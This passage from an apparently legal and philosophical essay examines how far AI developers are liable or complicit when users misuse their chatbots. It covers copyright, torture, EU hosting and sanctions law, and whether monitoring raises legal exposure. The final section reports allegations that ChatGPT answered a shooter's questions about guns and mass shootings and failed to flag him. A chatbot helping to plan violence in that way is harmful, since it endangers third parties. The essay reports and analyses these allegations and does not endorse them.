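She would have applied the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. That law also requires an intent to help the wrong succeed, but a court can sometimes infer that intent from what the defendant knew. If you give someone a gun, certain that he will shoot somebody, a court may find that you intended to aid the shooting even though you didn't want it to happen. Lepora and Goodin's example of handing Sam a match is similar.

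Such an inference requires specific knowledge. Sotomayor relied on *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), in which Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Court had little doubt that some dealers sold guns illegally and that the manufacturers knew it. But Mexico hadn't identified particular criminal sales, so it had to show "pervasive, systemic, and culpable assistance", and it couldn't. A plaintiff suing over the 24 accounts a developer hadn't found would face the same obstacle.

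Cox knew which connections infringers had used, but Sotomayor thought this was too little, because a notice didn't show who had used the connection. In a family home, it might have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password. Some connections served smaller internet providers with thousands of customers.

Giving identity so much weight is odd, since not knowing who the burglar was didn't excuse the person who lent him a ladder. A better reason for excusing Cox is that its main remedy was to cut off the whole connection, which would also have cut off everyone else in the house, dormitory or hospital. A developer may know as little about a person as Cox did when that person uses a stolen key or reaches Claude through a reseller, but it can still read each request and refuse that one alone.

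### How far *Cox* reaches

The Congressional Research Service, in *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), expects the *Cox* decision to make it harder to hold AI companies liable for their users' copyright infringement. The decision undercuts at least one earlier ruling about a chatbot. In April 2025, a federal judge in New York let newspapers pursue a claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users, finding it plausible that the company knew or had reason to know of the infringement. After *Cox*, plaintiffs would need to show that the developer induced infringement or offered a service tailored to it. They can still argue that the developer itself infringed when its model produced the copy, because *Cox* addressed only liability for what users do.

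Scholars disagree more about whether Thomas's opinion in *Cox v. Sony* was right than about what it changed. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, says the majority seemingly rejected the standard under which knowledge plus a material contribution was enough for liability. Goldman (2026), in *Quick Comments on the SCOTUS Cox v. Sony Ruling*, calls the "tailored to infringement" test brand-new, though he welcomes the result.

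The *Cox* decision applies only partly to other wrongs. Thomas relied on the Copyright Act's silence about liability for other people's infringement and on the Court's reluctance to go beyond its copyright precedents. Neither reason applies to a statute that expressly creates liability for aiding and abetting, such as the terrorism law in *Taamneh*. Trademark law has its own precedent, *Inwood*, which expressly covers a supplier who continues to serve a known infringer and which Thomas didn't mention. Providers will certainly cite *Cox* in trademark cases, but *Tiffany* still applies until a court rules otherwise.

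Victims of hacking or a smear campaign will often have to rely on state law. British Columbia, for example, claims under California law that OpenAI aided and abetted the Tumbler Ridge shooting, and *Cox* doesn't control that claim. California courts have required actual knowledge of the specific wrong that the defendant assisted. OpenAI can argue that it never knew of a plan to attack the school, whatever its reviewers knew about the shooter.

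Only two justices signed Sotomayor's opinion, but her reasoning may be more useful than the majority's in such cases because she based it on the general law of aiding and abetting. The investigator who traced the 40 accounts to an intelligence service knows much more than Cox did, and if her company kept answering them for another month, a court could plausibly infer that it intended to help. The company would reply that it gave these users the same service as everyone else, and that indifference isn't intent. That defense is weaker than Twitter's was, because the company's model would be writing the deceptive emails.

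### Cisco and the victims of foreign governments

People tortured or imprisoned by a foreign government sometimes sue American companies that supplied it. Practitioners of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, sued Cisco Systems in 2011 over the "Golden Shield", a surveillance system that they say Cisco designed to help the authorities find them. According to their complaint, Cisco promised in its marketing materials in China to tailor the system to the persecution of Falun Gong, and called the group's members "viruses" in internal files. No court has tested these allegations, but if they are true, Cisco did far more than serve a customer it had doubts about.

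On June 23, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* without making any finding about what Cisco knew. The plaintiffs had relied mainly on the Alien Tort Statute of 1789, which lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for six justices, held that the statute gives courts jurisdiction but no power to create new rights to sue. She left in place an earlier assumption that it covers three eighteenth-century offenses: piracy, violations of safe conduct and infringements of ambassadors' rights. Because courts can't create a right to sue over torture or arbitrary detention under the statute, they also can't create one for aiding and abetting those acts.

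One plaintiff had also sued two executives under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which applies to anyone who "subjects" another person to torture. Barrett held that the word doesn't cover people who merely help a torturer. Eight justices agreed with that result, although Jackson and Elena Kagan rejected part of the reasoning. Sotomayor dissented on both statutes. She argued that the suit would hardly damage relations with China, since Congress and several administrations had already condemned the persecution.

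According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's page on *Cisco Systems Inc. v. Doe* (2026), Cisco had also asked whether an accomplice under the Alien Tort Statute must intend to help or only know that it is helping. The justices did not need to answer that question, so the decision does not support the view that knowingly building such a system is innocent. On the alleged facts, Cisco would have been complicit even by Kutz's demanding test. But under the decision, people in the position of the Syrians whom a Claude user tried to recruit as informants could not use these two statutes to sue a developer for aiding their torture, even if it had knowingly helped the government that tortured them. They would have to turn to state law, a foreign court or prosecutors.

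### The European Union's rules

Article 6 of the Digital Services Act protects a company from liability for illegal material that it stores at a user's request, as long as it has no actual knowledge of the material. To be protected from claims for damages, the company must also be unaware of facts that make the illegality apparent. Once it has such knowledge or awareness, it keeps its protection only if it quickly removes the material or blocks access to it. According to the act's preamble, a general awareness that some people store illegal content on the service isn't enough to end this protection.

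Article 8 bars any general obligation to monitor what users store or to search for signs of illegal activity. Under Article 7, a company doesn't lose its protection merely because it investigates voluntarily, if it does so diligently and in good faith. That protection doesn't extend to what the investigation finds. In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), under an earlier law with nearly the same wording, the EU's Court of Justice said that a company can acquire the relevant knowledge through its own investigation.

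In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the same court held that a host loses its exemption only if it knows of specific illegal acts. YouTube automatically indexed and recommended videos and ran software to detect copyrighted material, but the court held that these practices alone didn't give YouTube such knowledge. By the same reasoning, a developer doesn't know what every conversation contains just because a classifier has processed them all.

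The judges gave general knowledge a larger role in deciding whether a platform *itself* infringes copyright. A platform may infringe if it knows, or ought to know, that users in general are sharing protected works illegally, and fails to take the technical measures expected of a reasonably diligent operator. Such a platform owes precautions for much the same reason as Simons's builder. A later directive sets separate rules for large content-sharing services.

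The court went further in *Russmedia* (2025). On a Romanian website, someone had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. The court held that data protection law made the operator jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement, and that it couldn't rely on the liability exemption for hosts. The court said the operator should have identified advertisements containing sensitive data before publishing them and checked who was placing them. One European law can therefore require a company to take precautions over material that another doesn't require it to monitor.

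### Whether a chatbot provider is a host

These rules assume that users supply the harmful material and that the company stores or carries it. A chatbot user supplies prompts and files, but the company's model writes the answer. Article 6 may protect a developer that stores a stolen password list uploaded by a user. It seems unlikely to protect the developer when its model writes a phishing email, because the user didn't provide that information. Losing the exemption wouldn't by itself make the developer liable, since a claimant would still have to prove a wrong under national law.

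Section 230 of the American Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The Supreme Court avoided interpreting it when it decided *Taamneh*. A developer could argue that Section 230 covers a chatbot's output because the chatbot only rearranges what users and websites have provided. That argument is plausible when a user asks the chatbot to correct the spelling in his own text, but much less so when it writes 50 tweets from a one-line request.

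Even a service that only hosts material may acquire a duty when it learns of a specific item. In 2025 the federal appeals court in California let two plaintiffs pursue a claim that Twitter had negligently delayed reporting a sexual video of them as minors to NCMEC. The claim could go ahead because federal law requires providers to report such material. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* couldn't identify an independent duty of this kind.

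### Sanctions

American sanctions depend mainly on who the customer is. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) lists people and organizations that Americans may not do business with, including the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company behind several influence operations. The ban also covers any company at least half owned by listed parties, even if the company itself isn't listed. Americans also may not do business with any part of the North Korean government.

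Civil liability for serving a listed party is strict, meaning that a company can owe a penalty even if it neither knew nor had reason to know whom it was serving. The customer doesn't have to do any harm either. If the intelligence officer who wants help with his daughter's algebra is on the list, answering him may be a violation. Conversely, a developer could help an unlisted Chinese contractor spy on dissidents without breaking these rules. The main sanctions statute exempts informational materials such as published books, but OFAC doesn't extend the exemption to work that a company creates for a customer, so a chatbot's answers probably don't qualify.

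In 2019 Apple agreed to pay $466,912 for dealing through its App Store with a Slovenian software company under US sanctions. Apple's screening software had failed to match "SIS DOO" in its records with "SIS d.o.o." on the sanctions list. The maximum penalty was more than $74 million, but Apple had reported the matter itself, and the US Treasury's sanctions office (OFAC) didn't consider the case egregious.

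Knowledge affects the penalty mainly through that last judgment, because OFAC gives the most weight to whether the company acted willfully or recklessly and whether it was aware of the conduct. Suppose a listed company pays a developer $20 a month for a year, which makes 12 violations. The maximum penalty set in 2025 is $377,700 for each small transaction. Under OFAC's guidelines, the starting penalties would be as follows.

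| | Developer reports itself | Developer does not report itself |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $120 | $12,000 |
| Egregious | About $2.3 million | About $4.5 million |

OFAC then adjusts the amount for factors such as the company's compliance program and cooperation. The company generally gets the lower figure only if it tells OFAC before any government agency learns of the violation, so publishing a takedown report first could disqualify it. Deliberate violations can also be crimes.

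OFAC also considers information that a company has but doesn't use. BitGo, which provides digital wallets, recorded its customers' IP addresses for login security but didn't check whether they came from embargoed places such as Iran and Crimea. OFAC concluded that BitGo had reason to know where those customers were, and BitGo paid $98,830 in 2020. A developer whose investigators use IP addresses to link accounts would struggle to argue that it couldn't also use them to comply with sanctions. EU sanctions regulations are more forgiving, and normally excuse a company that didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking them.

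Once a developer identifies a listed customer, it must stop serving them. If the customer has prepaid, the developer must freeze the balance rather than refund it, and report it to OFAC within ten business days. Identifying the actor therefore has consequences here that it lacks in most questions of complicity. A developer has these duties if it traces misuse to a listed company, but not if it finds only that the misuse "likely originated in China."

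A separate criminal statute forbids knowingly giving material support, including services, to a foreign terrorist organization. The provider must know that the organization is on the government's list of such organizations or engages in terrorism, but the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that the provider needn't intend to further its attacks. If an investigator learns that an account belongs to ISIS, the developer can't rely on *Taamneh* to keep it open, because that decision concerned civil liability for a particular attack.

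| Rule | Knowledge required | Effect of identifying an actor |
|---|---|---|
| US trademark law (*Tiffany*) | Knowledge of particular infringing listings | Provider may be liable if it keeps serving the infringer |
| DMCA safe harbor for hosts (*Viacom*) | Specific infringement, either known or obvious from known facts | Host must remove infringing material it has found to keep its protection |
| Willful blindness (*Global-Tech*) | Belief that a fact is highly probable, plus deliberate steps to avoid confirming it | A strong lead that staff refuse to check can count as knowledge |
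| Civil aiding of terrorism (*Taamneh*) | Conscious and culpable participation in the attack | Helps to prove participation but isn't enough alone |
| Liability for users' copyright infringement (*Cox*) | Intent, shown by inducement or a tailored service | None by itself |
| Alien Tort Statute and Torture Victim Protection Act (*Cisco*) | Irrelevant, since no claim for aiding torture exists | None |
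| EU hosting exemption (Digital Services Act, Article 6) | Actual knowledge, or for damages awareness of facts that make illegality apparent | Host must act quickly on illegal material it has found or lose its protection |
| Platform's own infringement in EU copyright law (*YouTube and Cyando*) | Specific knowledge, or general knowledge without reasonable precautions | Platform must remove infringing works it knows of, and owes precautions even before that |
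| US material support for terrorism | Knowledge that the organization is listed or engages in terrorism | Continued service can be a crime |
| US civil sanctions liability | None | Provider must stop and freeze any balance, and continuing raises the penalty |

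## Whether better monitoring increases the developer's exposure

Many of these rules are stricter for a provider that has identified a wrongdoer than for one that hasn't, so a company's lawyers may well ask why its security staff should look for misuse. A victim's lawyer may later use any flag, reviewer's note or message to a manager as evidence before a jury.

### The case for looking less

Two hypothetical developers each begin the year with 100 hostile accounts. The first has no investigators and deletes its logs every night. The second finds 60 of the accounts, bans them within the hour and estimates in a memo that about 40 remain. A victim of one of those 40 sues the second developer. Her lawyers obtain its files and show the jury that the staff knew how such operations worked, had a tool that recognized them and had estimated how many they were missing. If she had sued the first developer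 instead, her lawyers would have found almost nothing, even though it went on helping all 100 accounts, and its employees could truthfully have sworn that they had never heard of the one that harmed her.

OpenAI's recent experience gives this worry some support. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) describes suits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting that depend on what staff allegedly recommended after OpenAI's system flagged the shooter. OpenAI denies the claims. If no system had flagged her, there would have been no recommendation to overrule.

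Florida prosecutors are seeking similar records about another shooting. News From The States reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sought information about which OpenAI staff had designed and enforced its internal policies, to help establish "what people knew". Florida also sued the company in June 2026, and in September it asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. According to Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*, Uthmeier's office justified the request partly by citing OpenAI's own disclosures about its security failures, so those disclosures gave the state material to use against the company.

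### Arlen's argument

Legal scholars worried about this problem long before chatbots existed. In *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, Arlen (1994) examined American companies' criminal liability for their employees' crimes. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) note that this liability covers crimes by salesmen, clerks and truck drivers, even those who disobeyed express instructions. One would expect a company with this liability to watch its employees closely.

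Arlen argued that monitoring employees affects a company's expected fines in two ways. It deters some crimes, but it also makes the authorities more likely to learn of the rest, because the company's own investigators produce the evidence. Suppose that employees of an unmonitored company commit ten crimes a year, that the authorities discover one in ten, and that the fine is $1 million for each crime discovered. The company expects to pay $1 million a year. If monitoring reduces the crimes to six but raises the chance of discovery to 30 percent, the company expects to pay $1.8 million, plus the investigators' salaries.

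A larger fine doesn't help in this example. At $10 million per crime, the company expects to pay $10 million without monitoring and $18 million with it, so it has an even stronger reason not to monitor.

The argument has become a standard criticism of corporate criminal liability. Coffee (2022) distinguishes the economists who make it from an older group of critics, who object that a company has no guilty mind to punish. Hamdani and Klement apply a similar argument to professional firms such as Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that fell apart after its conviction. They show that penalties harsh enough to destroy a firm might discourage it from monitoring for misconduct, and identify conditions under which civil fines might deter misconduct better.

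These theoretical results apply only partly to AI developers. An employer is automatically liable for its employees, but a developer isn't automatically liable for its customers, so a plaintiff has to show that the developer itself was at fault. The benefits of monitoring also differ. An employee who expects to get caught may decide not to commit the crime, while an intelligence officer who expects a ban will probably open a second account. The ban at least interrupts his work, though, whereas discovering an embezzler's theft doesn't undo it.

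### An invented model

A simple model shows when monitoring would increase a developer's exposure. All the figures in it are invented. Let *N* be the number of misusing accounts, *h* the harm that each does if nobody stops it, *d* the detection rate, and *q* the chance that a court or the public holds the developer responsible for an account it missed. If the cost to the developer is proportional to the harm, then

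Exposure = *q* × (1 − *d*) × *N* × *h*.

The model assumes for now that the developer bans each account it finds before the account does any harm.

With 100 accounts, no monitoring and *q* at 0.05, the accounts do 100*h* of harm and the developer's exposure is 5*h*. If the developer finds and stops 60 percent of them, the harm falls to 40*h* and, with *q* unchanged, its exposure falls to 2*h*. But if its records help plaintiffs enough to raise *q* to 0.20, its exposure rises to 0.20 × 40*h*, or 8*h*, despite the reduction in harm.

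To find where exposure starts to rise, compare the old values of *q* and *d* with the new ones. *N* and *h* cancel, and exposure rises if

*q*(new) / *q*(old) > (1 − *d*(old)) / (1 − *d*(new)).

Exposure rises only if *q* grows by a larger factor than the number of missed accounts shrinks by. Going from 100 missed accounts to 40 is a factor of 2.5, so *q* would have to end up above 0.125. For a very small improvement, the condition becomes *q*′/*q* > 1/(1 − *d*), where *q*′ is the rate at which *q* rises with *d*. The first percentage point of detection removes 1 percent of a company's missed accounts, but going from 90 to 91 percent removes a tenth of those it still misses, so *q* would have to rise by about a tenth of its value to cancel the benefit.

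Suppose *q* rises steadily with the detection rate, at a pace that takes it through 0.20 at 60 percent.

| Detection rate | *q* | Accounts missed | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.05 | 100 | 5*h* |
| 20% | 0.10 | 80 | 8*h* |
| 40% | 0.15 | 60 | 9*h* |
| 60% | 0.20 | 40 | 8*h* |
| 80% | 0.25 | 20 | 5*h* |
| 90% | 0.275 | 10 | 2.75*h* |

Exposure peaks at a detection rate of 40 percent and then falls, and above 80 percent the company is less exposed than if it had not monitored at all. Even if *q* rose to 1, exposure would fall below the original 5*h* once the company found more than 95 percent of the accounts. On these figures, a company that barely monitors has a selfish reason to stop, but one that already finds most of the accounts has a selfish reason to find more. An executive therefore needs to know his company's detection rate to judge whether more monitoring would increase its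 exposure.

Nobody has measured *q*, and it could fall as monitoring improves, because the jury in a negligence case asks whether the company took reasonable care, and good monitoring is the obvious evidence that it did. If juries would hold the company responsible for a missed account 20 percent of the time when it didn't monitor and 5 percent when it monitored well, raising the detection rate from 0 to 60 percent would cut its exposure from 20*h* to 2*h*.

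The formula also leaves out the accounts the company finds. This is a serious omission because the Tumbler Ridge suits concern an account that OpenAI did find. Suppose each of the 60 accounts did a quarter of its harm before the ban, and the company has a 20 percent chance of being responsible for that harm too. This adds 60 × 0.25*h* × 0.20, or 3*h*, for a total of 11*h*. The company can reduce the added 3*h* by finding accounts sooner.

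Exposure looks quite different under a rule that punishes only knowing service. The company then answers only for the harm that an account does between discovery and the ban. If that is 1 percent of each account's harm, and courts always hold the company responsible for it, exposure at a detection rate of 60 percent is 60 × 0.01*h*, or 0.6*h*. A company that dawdles until a fifth of the harm has happened in that interval faces 12*h*. (Since *Cox*, American copyright law doesn't treat even this as enough.)

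Under such a rule, a company that monitors well and bans promptly faces almost no legal risk, but a company that never monitors faces none. The rule therefore removes a legal deterrent to monitoring but doesn't give companies a legal incentive to do it.

### Whether chosen ignorance excuses

A company that stops monitoring for misuse to limit its legal exposure has chosen to be ignorant, and that ignorance doesn't excuse it morally, however a court would treat it.

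Philosophers disagree about exactly what to blame the developer for. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), Holly Smith imagines a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. A medical journal had warned against this treatment, but he hadn't read the issue. Smith distinguishes the earlier "benighting act", which leaves someone ignorant, from the wrong he later does unwittingly. The doctor is plainly to blame for not reading the journal. It is harder to say whether he is also to blame for the blindness, since he was trying to help when he treated the baby.

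Suppose two developers switch off their detection systems in January to avoid creating evidence. By chance, one goes on to serve 40 intelligence operatives and the other serves none. Their benighting acts were equally bad, and anyone who thinks that luck shouldn't affect blame will blame them equally. But only the first developer contributed to someone else's wrongdoing, so only the first can be complicit. It is complicit by Lepora and Goodin's standard, because it could and should have found out about the operatives.

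The reason for the ignorance also matters. *Contrived Ignorance* (1999), by the philosopher of law David Luban, is mainly about lawyers and executives who avoid learning what would incriminate them, whom he divides into foxes and ostriches. The fox arranges not to know so that he can deny everything later, and Luban sees no reason to treat him more leniently than someone who knew. The ostrich avoids the truth because it would be painful or would force him to act. How much to blame him depends partly on whether he would have gone ahead anyway if he had known.

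A developer whose lawyer tells the reviewers to stop writing things down, so that no plaintiff can quote them, is a fox. One whose managers keep postponing an audit because they dread the result is more of an ostrich. If it has always banned the operatives it did find, that suggests it would have stopped serving these too, and it deserves some credit for that. (The credit is limited, because it could have stopped them simply by looking.)

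Alexander Sarch, in *Criminally Ignorant* (2019), asks when the law may treat a willfully ignorant person as though he had known. He argues that such a person can be as culpable as someone who acted with full knowledge if he failed seriously enough in his duty to inform himself, but that a minor failure isn't enough. On this account, a developer that refuses to run an easy search for a pattern it knows, because it expects to find something, has failed about as badly as it could, while one that declines to have staff read ten million people's conversations may not have failed at all. The legal test for willful blindness, which requires a strong suspicion about a particular fact, reflects less of this difference than Sarch's account does.

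Still, someone who doesn't know often seems less culpable than someone who does. An investigator who reads the operatives' emails, sees which ministry they are attacking and leaves the accounts open for the revenue has recognized the wrong and decided to continue. Managers who dismantled the monitoring system never knew of any particular victim. Douglas Husak and Craig Callender argued in 1994 that willful ignorance isn't always as bad as knowledge, and that seems right for a single operation.

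But a company that dismantles its monitoring becomes ignorant of many operations at once. If failing to stop an operation through chosen ignorance is half as bad as knowingly serving one, a company that chooses not to know about 100 operations has done more wrong than a company that knowingly serves ten. Culpability doesn't add up so neatly, and Simons warned against adding up justified risks until they look like knowing harm. But his warning doesn't apply if the managers dismantled the monitoring to keep evidence from the victims, because that reason can't justify the risks.

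### Ignorance for the sake of privacy

Some developers have a good reason to know little about their users. A service that encrypts conversations or deletes them after a few days protects dissidents and patients, but also makes spies harder to find. A rule that treated all avoidable ignorance as wrongful would apply to that service too.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, argues that developers of AI assistants can be fiduciaries of their users, somewhat like trustees, because users come to rely on a system that the developer controls. The resulting duty of care includes an "obligation to know". A developer breaches it by failing to detect a pattern of gradually accumulating harm that it could have detected, such as users becoming delusional over months of conversation, even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange also considers why a developer chose its architecture.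 Choosing one to protect privacy limits what the duty requires, but choosing one to avoid learning what the developer ought to know evades the duty.

Lange writes about harm to users, so his argument needs a further step to cover people whom users attack. A ministry whose passwords a spy has stolen never entrusted anything to the developer, so the developer doesn't owe it a trustee's loyalty. A fiduciary duty to users may even be a reason not to read their conversations to protect strangers, and Lange points out that the obligation to know gives the developer power over the people it watches. But the distinction between the two kinds of architecture doesn't depend on the fiduciary theory, and it also applies to misuse.

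It is difficult to apply because any company can claim to care about privacy. Lange proposes that the developer document its protocols and let outsiders review its claims about what monitoring is feasible. These reviewers would have no commercial ties to the developer and could publish what they find. They could ask whether the company would have chosen the same design if no court could ever see its logs, and check whether it treats its data consistently. If a developer keeps every conversation to train its next model but deletes its security reviewers' notes after a week, privacy is fairly clearly not its reason for deleting them.

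### Changing the incentives

If the law makes monitoring costly, legislators can change the law. American experience offers several models, and each has drawbacks.

Congress faced almost exactly this problem with online services in the 1990s. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on one of its bulletin boards. Stratton Oakmont sued Prodigy for libel. Three years earlier, a federal court had let Prodigy's rival CompuServe off in a similar case, largely because CompuServe did not review what it carried. Prodigy did. It advertised itself as a family service, screened messages for offensive words and appointed volunteers who could delete posts. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York judge held that this control made Prodigy a publisher, with a publisher's liability for everything on its boards. Prodigy's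 users were posting about 60,000 messages a day, far more than its staff could read. (The accusation against Stratton Oakmont was well founded, and its leaders later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.)

An online service was now legally safer if it moderated nothing. Congress responded the next year with Section 230. Under Section 230, a service is not treated as the publisher of what others post, and it is protected when it removes objectionable material in good faith. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court read the law to protect services even after someone notifies them of a defamatory post. The court reasoned, much as Arlen does, that if notice created liability, services would stop screening their own boards because screening would give them notice more often.

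That reading solves the incentive problem but leaves victims with little recourse. A service that looks for libel and finds it isn't liable, whether it removes the libel or leaves it up. Immunity this broad would remove the penalty a developer faces for having found the 40 accounts in March, but also the legal pressure to close them in April.

Section 230 may not cover what a chatbot writes. Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023, "I don't think Section 230 is even the right framework," according to Semafor. A narrower law would suit developers better. It could establish that investigating in good faith doesn't by itself make a developer liable for the accounts it misses, but that the developer is still responsible if it continues to serve the accounts it finds. The European Digital Services Act takes roughly this approach for hosts.

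Arlen also considered a privilege that would keep the results of a company's own monitoring out of evidence against it. Reviewers could then write down what they think, but the families in Tumbler Ridge would lose the records that could best show whether OpenAI's managers ignored a warning. Legislators could instead reduce the punishment for companies that monitor and report, as sanctions officials do when a company turns itself in. This keeps the evidence available, but the reduction has to be large enough to outweigh the extra chance of getting caught. In the example of the ten crimes, the fine for a company that monitors would have to fall by more than 44 percent for monitoring to save it money, even if the investigations cost nothing.

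The law on child sexual abuse material requires providers to report what they find but expressly does not require them to search. A large provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined $850,000 for a first offense, while one that never searches will seldom have anything to report. In 2023, Meta searched for the material on a large scale and made more than 30 million reports, while Apple, which had abandoned a plan to scan photographs, mostly did not search and made 267.

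Congress left the search voluntary because, if the government compelled companies to search, courts might treat them as government agents. The constitutional limits on searches without a warrant could then keep the evidence out of a trial. A law requiring developers to search for violent users and report them to the police would raise the same problem.

American law requires banks to monitor for money laundering and report suspicious transactions, and it protects them from civil suits over those reports. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain the reports, though they can obtain the underlying account records. Banks that fail to monitor can face large penalties. In 2024 TD Bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay about $3 billion after leaving 92 percent of its transaction volume unmonitored for more than six years.

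The economist Előd Takáts described the risk of this approach in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank that fails to report a real launderer pays a fine, but one that reports an innocent customer pays little or nothing. As the fine rises, the bank reports customers on weaker and weaker suspicion. The government can't tell the serious reports from the defensive ones, so each report becomes less informative, and beyond some point higher fines make enforcement worse. Takáts suggests lowering the fines and charging banks a fee for every report to make them more selective.

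The effect could be large for a developer. Suppose its reviewers are worried about 1,000 users, of whom 30 are dangerous, and the police have time to investigate 100. If the reviewers report only the 100 who worry them most, and 20 of these are dangerous, the police find 20. If they report all 1,000 without ranking them and the police pick 100 at random, the police find about three. The reviewers could rank the reports, but a company that fears lawsuits won't want a record that it ranked a future killer as low priority.

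Protection from lawsuits over reports makes this worse because it removes one of the few deterrents to reporting an innocent person. A report also harms that person more when it describes his conversations rather than his bank transfers. For state-linked hacking and propaganda, a duty to report may add little, since the developer often can't say who the actor is. The law would come closer to fixing the problem Arlen identified if it required developers to carry out ordinary searches and penalized serious neglect but not honest misses.

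### The Florida State University suits

OpenAI now faces suits over a user it had not identified, as far as anyone outside the company knows. On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. Prosecutors have charged Phoenix Ikner, who was a student there. He has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is set for June 8, 2027, according to WTXL's *Accused FSU shooter Phoenix Ikner appears in court for motion hearing*.

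The most detailed account of his conversations with ChatGPT is Mother Jones' *Inside a mass shooter's harrowing history with ChatGPT* (2026). In the 12 months before the shooting, he sent more than 6,600 messages, many of them about homework, video games and sports. In dozens of conversations he also wrote about loneliness, suicide and extremist violence. A month before the shooting, he asked about crashing a Hummer into a gas pump and about the number of people killed at Columbine and Virginia Tech. In the last three hours before it, he asked eight questions about guns and 11 about mass shootings, and then asked when the student union was busiest.

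By August 2026, OpenAI had not said whether its systems ever flagged any of this. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes a spokesperson, Kate Waters, as saying that OpenAI identified an account believed to be the suspect's after learning of the shooting and proactively passed the information on. Mother Jones takes this to mean that the company found the account only after the shooting.

The statement is about connecting an account with a suspect, so that reading, though natural, may be wrong. A classifier could have flagged a conversation in March that nobody read, or a reviewer could have read it and taken no action. OpenAI had classifiers for violent content by 2024, and its privacy policy already allowed monitoring. If no system flagged the suspect, OpenAI had only statistical knowledge that some users were planning violence. If a flag went unread, the question is whether the company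 had a reasonable way of getting such flags to a reviewer. If a reviewer read his messages and did nothing, the case begins to resemble Tumbler Ridge.

The lawsuits over the FSU shooting don't depend on OpenAI having flagged the shooter's use of ChatGPT. Vandana Joshi, whose husband Tiru Chabba died in the shooting, sued in May 2026. Her claims include wrongful death, gross negligence, products liability and failure to warn (Gold, 2026, *ChatGPT encouraged FSU shooter, victim's family alleges in new lawsuit*). According to the complaint, ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never properly designed to recognize the threat (quoted in EIN Presswire, 2026, *LAWSUIT*). Survivors have also sued, including Reese Gourley (Cross, August 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

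The clearest example is Madison Askins's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026). Askins, a bystander injured by the gunfire, alleges that ChatGPT failed to "flag, escalate, restrict, suspend, or report" the conversations, so the failure to detect Ikner is itself one of her accusations. She repeatedly alleges that OpenAI "knew or should have known" mostly general facts, such as that ChatGPT could give advice on weapons and could miss warning signs spread over many conversations. This is the knowledge that Simons's builder has, and Askins uses it for the same purpose, to argue that the company owed everyone better precautions. She lists several, including detecting risk cumulatively across a user's conversations and having a human check the dangerous ones.

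Her complaint also uses OpenAI's monitoring against it. It quotes the company's description of how it sends conversations to a small team of reviewers when users are planning harm, as evidence that ChatGPT's design includes such a system. The lawyers who favor less monitoring would have predicted this. But the quotation is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI published the description in August 2025, four months after the shooting.

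OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suits, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT isn't a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A widow has replied that the First Amendment can't shield the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On November 25, OpenAI moved to dismiss several amended versions of the suits (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

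If OpenAI did not flag Ikner, that helps it with some of these claims. It can argue much more plausibly that it could not have known, an argument it can hardly make in the same form about a user whom its own staff had reviewed and banned. Any comparison with the therapist in *Tarasoff*, who had met his patient, is also weaker. But not having flagged Ikner protects OpenAI much less against a claim of negligence or defective design, because the plaintiff in such a case complains that the company should have noticed.

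Those plaintiffs still have to show that better monitoring would have made a difference. The most alarming questions came in the last three hours, and the final one, about a shotgun's safety catch, came about three minutes before the attack. A reviewer who read flagged conversations the next morning would have been too late, although the model could have refused to answer. The earlier messages left more time to act but were more ambiguous. Many students ask about Columbine, and a system that flagged them all would overwhelm its reviewers. A system that considered the guns, the suicidal messages and the interest in school shootings together might have done much better, so the court may have to decide what a reasonable developer could have built by April 2025.

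The criminal investigation depends more on what individual employees knew. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* says the investigation will determine whether OpenAI bears criminal responsibility for ChatGPT's actions. OpenAI's logs could help its defense if they show that no system flagged Ikner and no employee read his messages, because that would be good evidence that nobody at the company knew. A developer that had deleted its logs would have to ask prosecutors to believe it without that evidence.

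Comparing the Florida and Canadian cases doesn't show how a flag affects exposure. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, counted 30 new suits over Tumbler Ridge alone in early September, many more than the FSU shooting has produced. But the Tumbler Ridge shooting also had over four times as many victims, and no court has yet held OpenAI liable for either. So far, the cases show only that OpenAI can face lawsuits, subpoenas and bad publicity even when it hasn't flagged the user.

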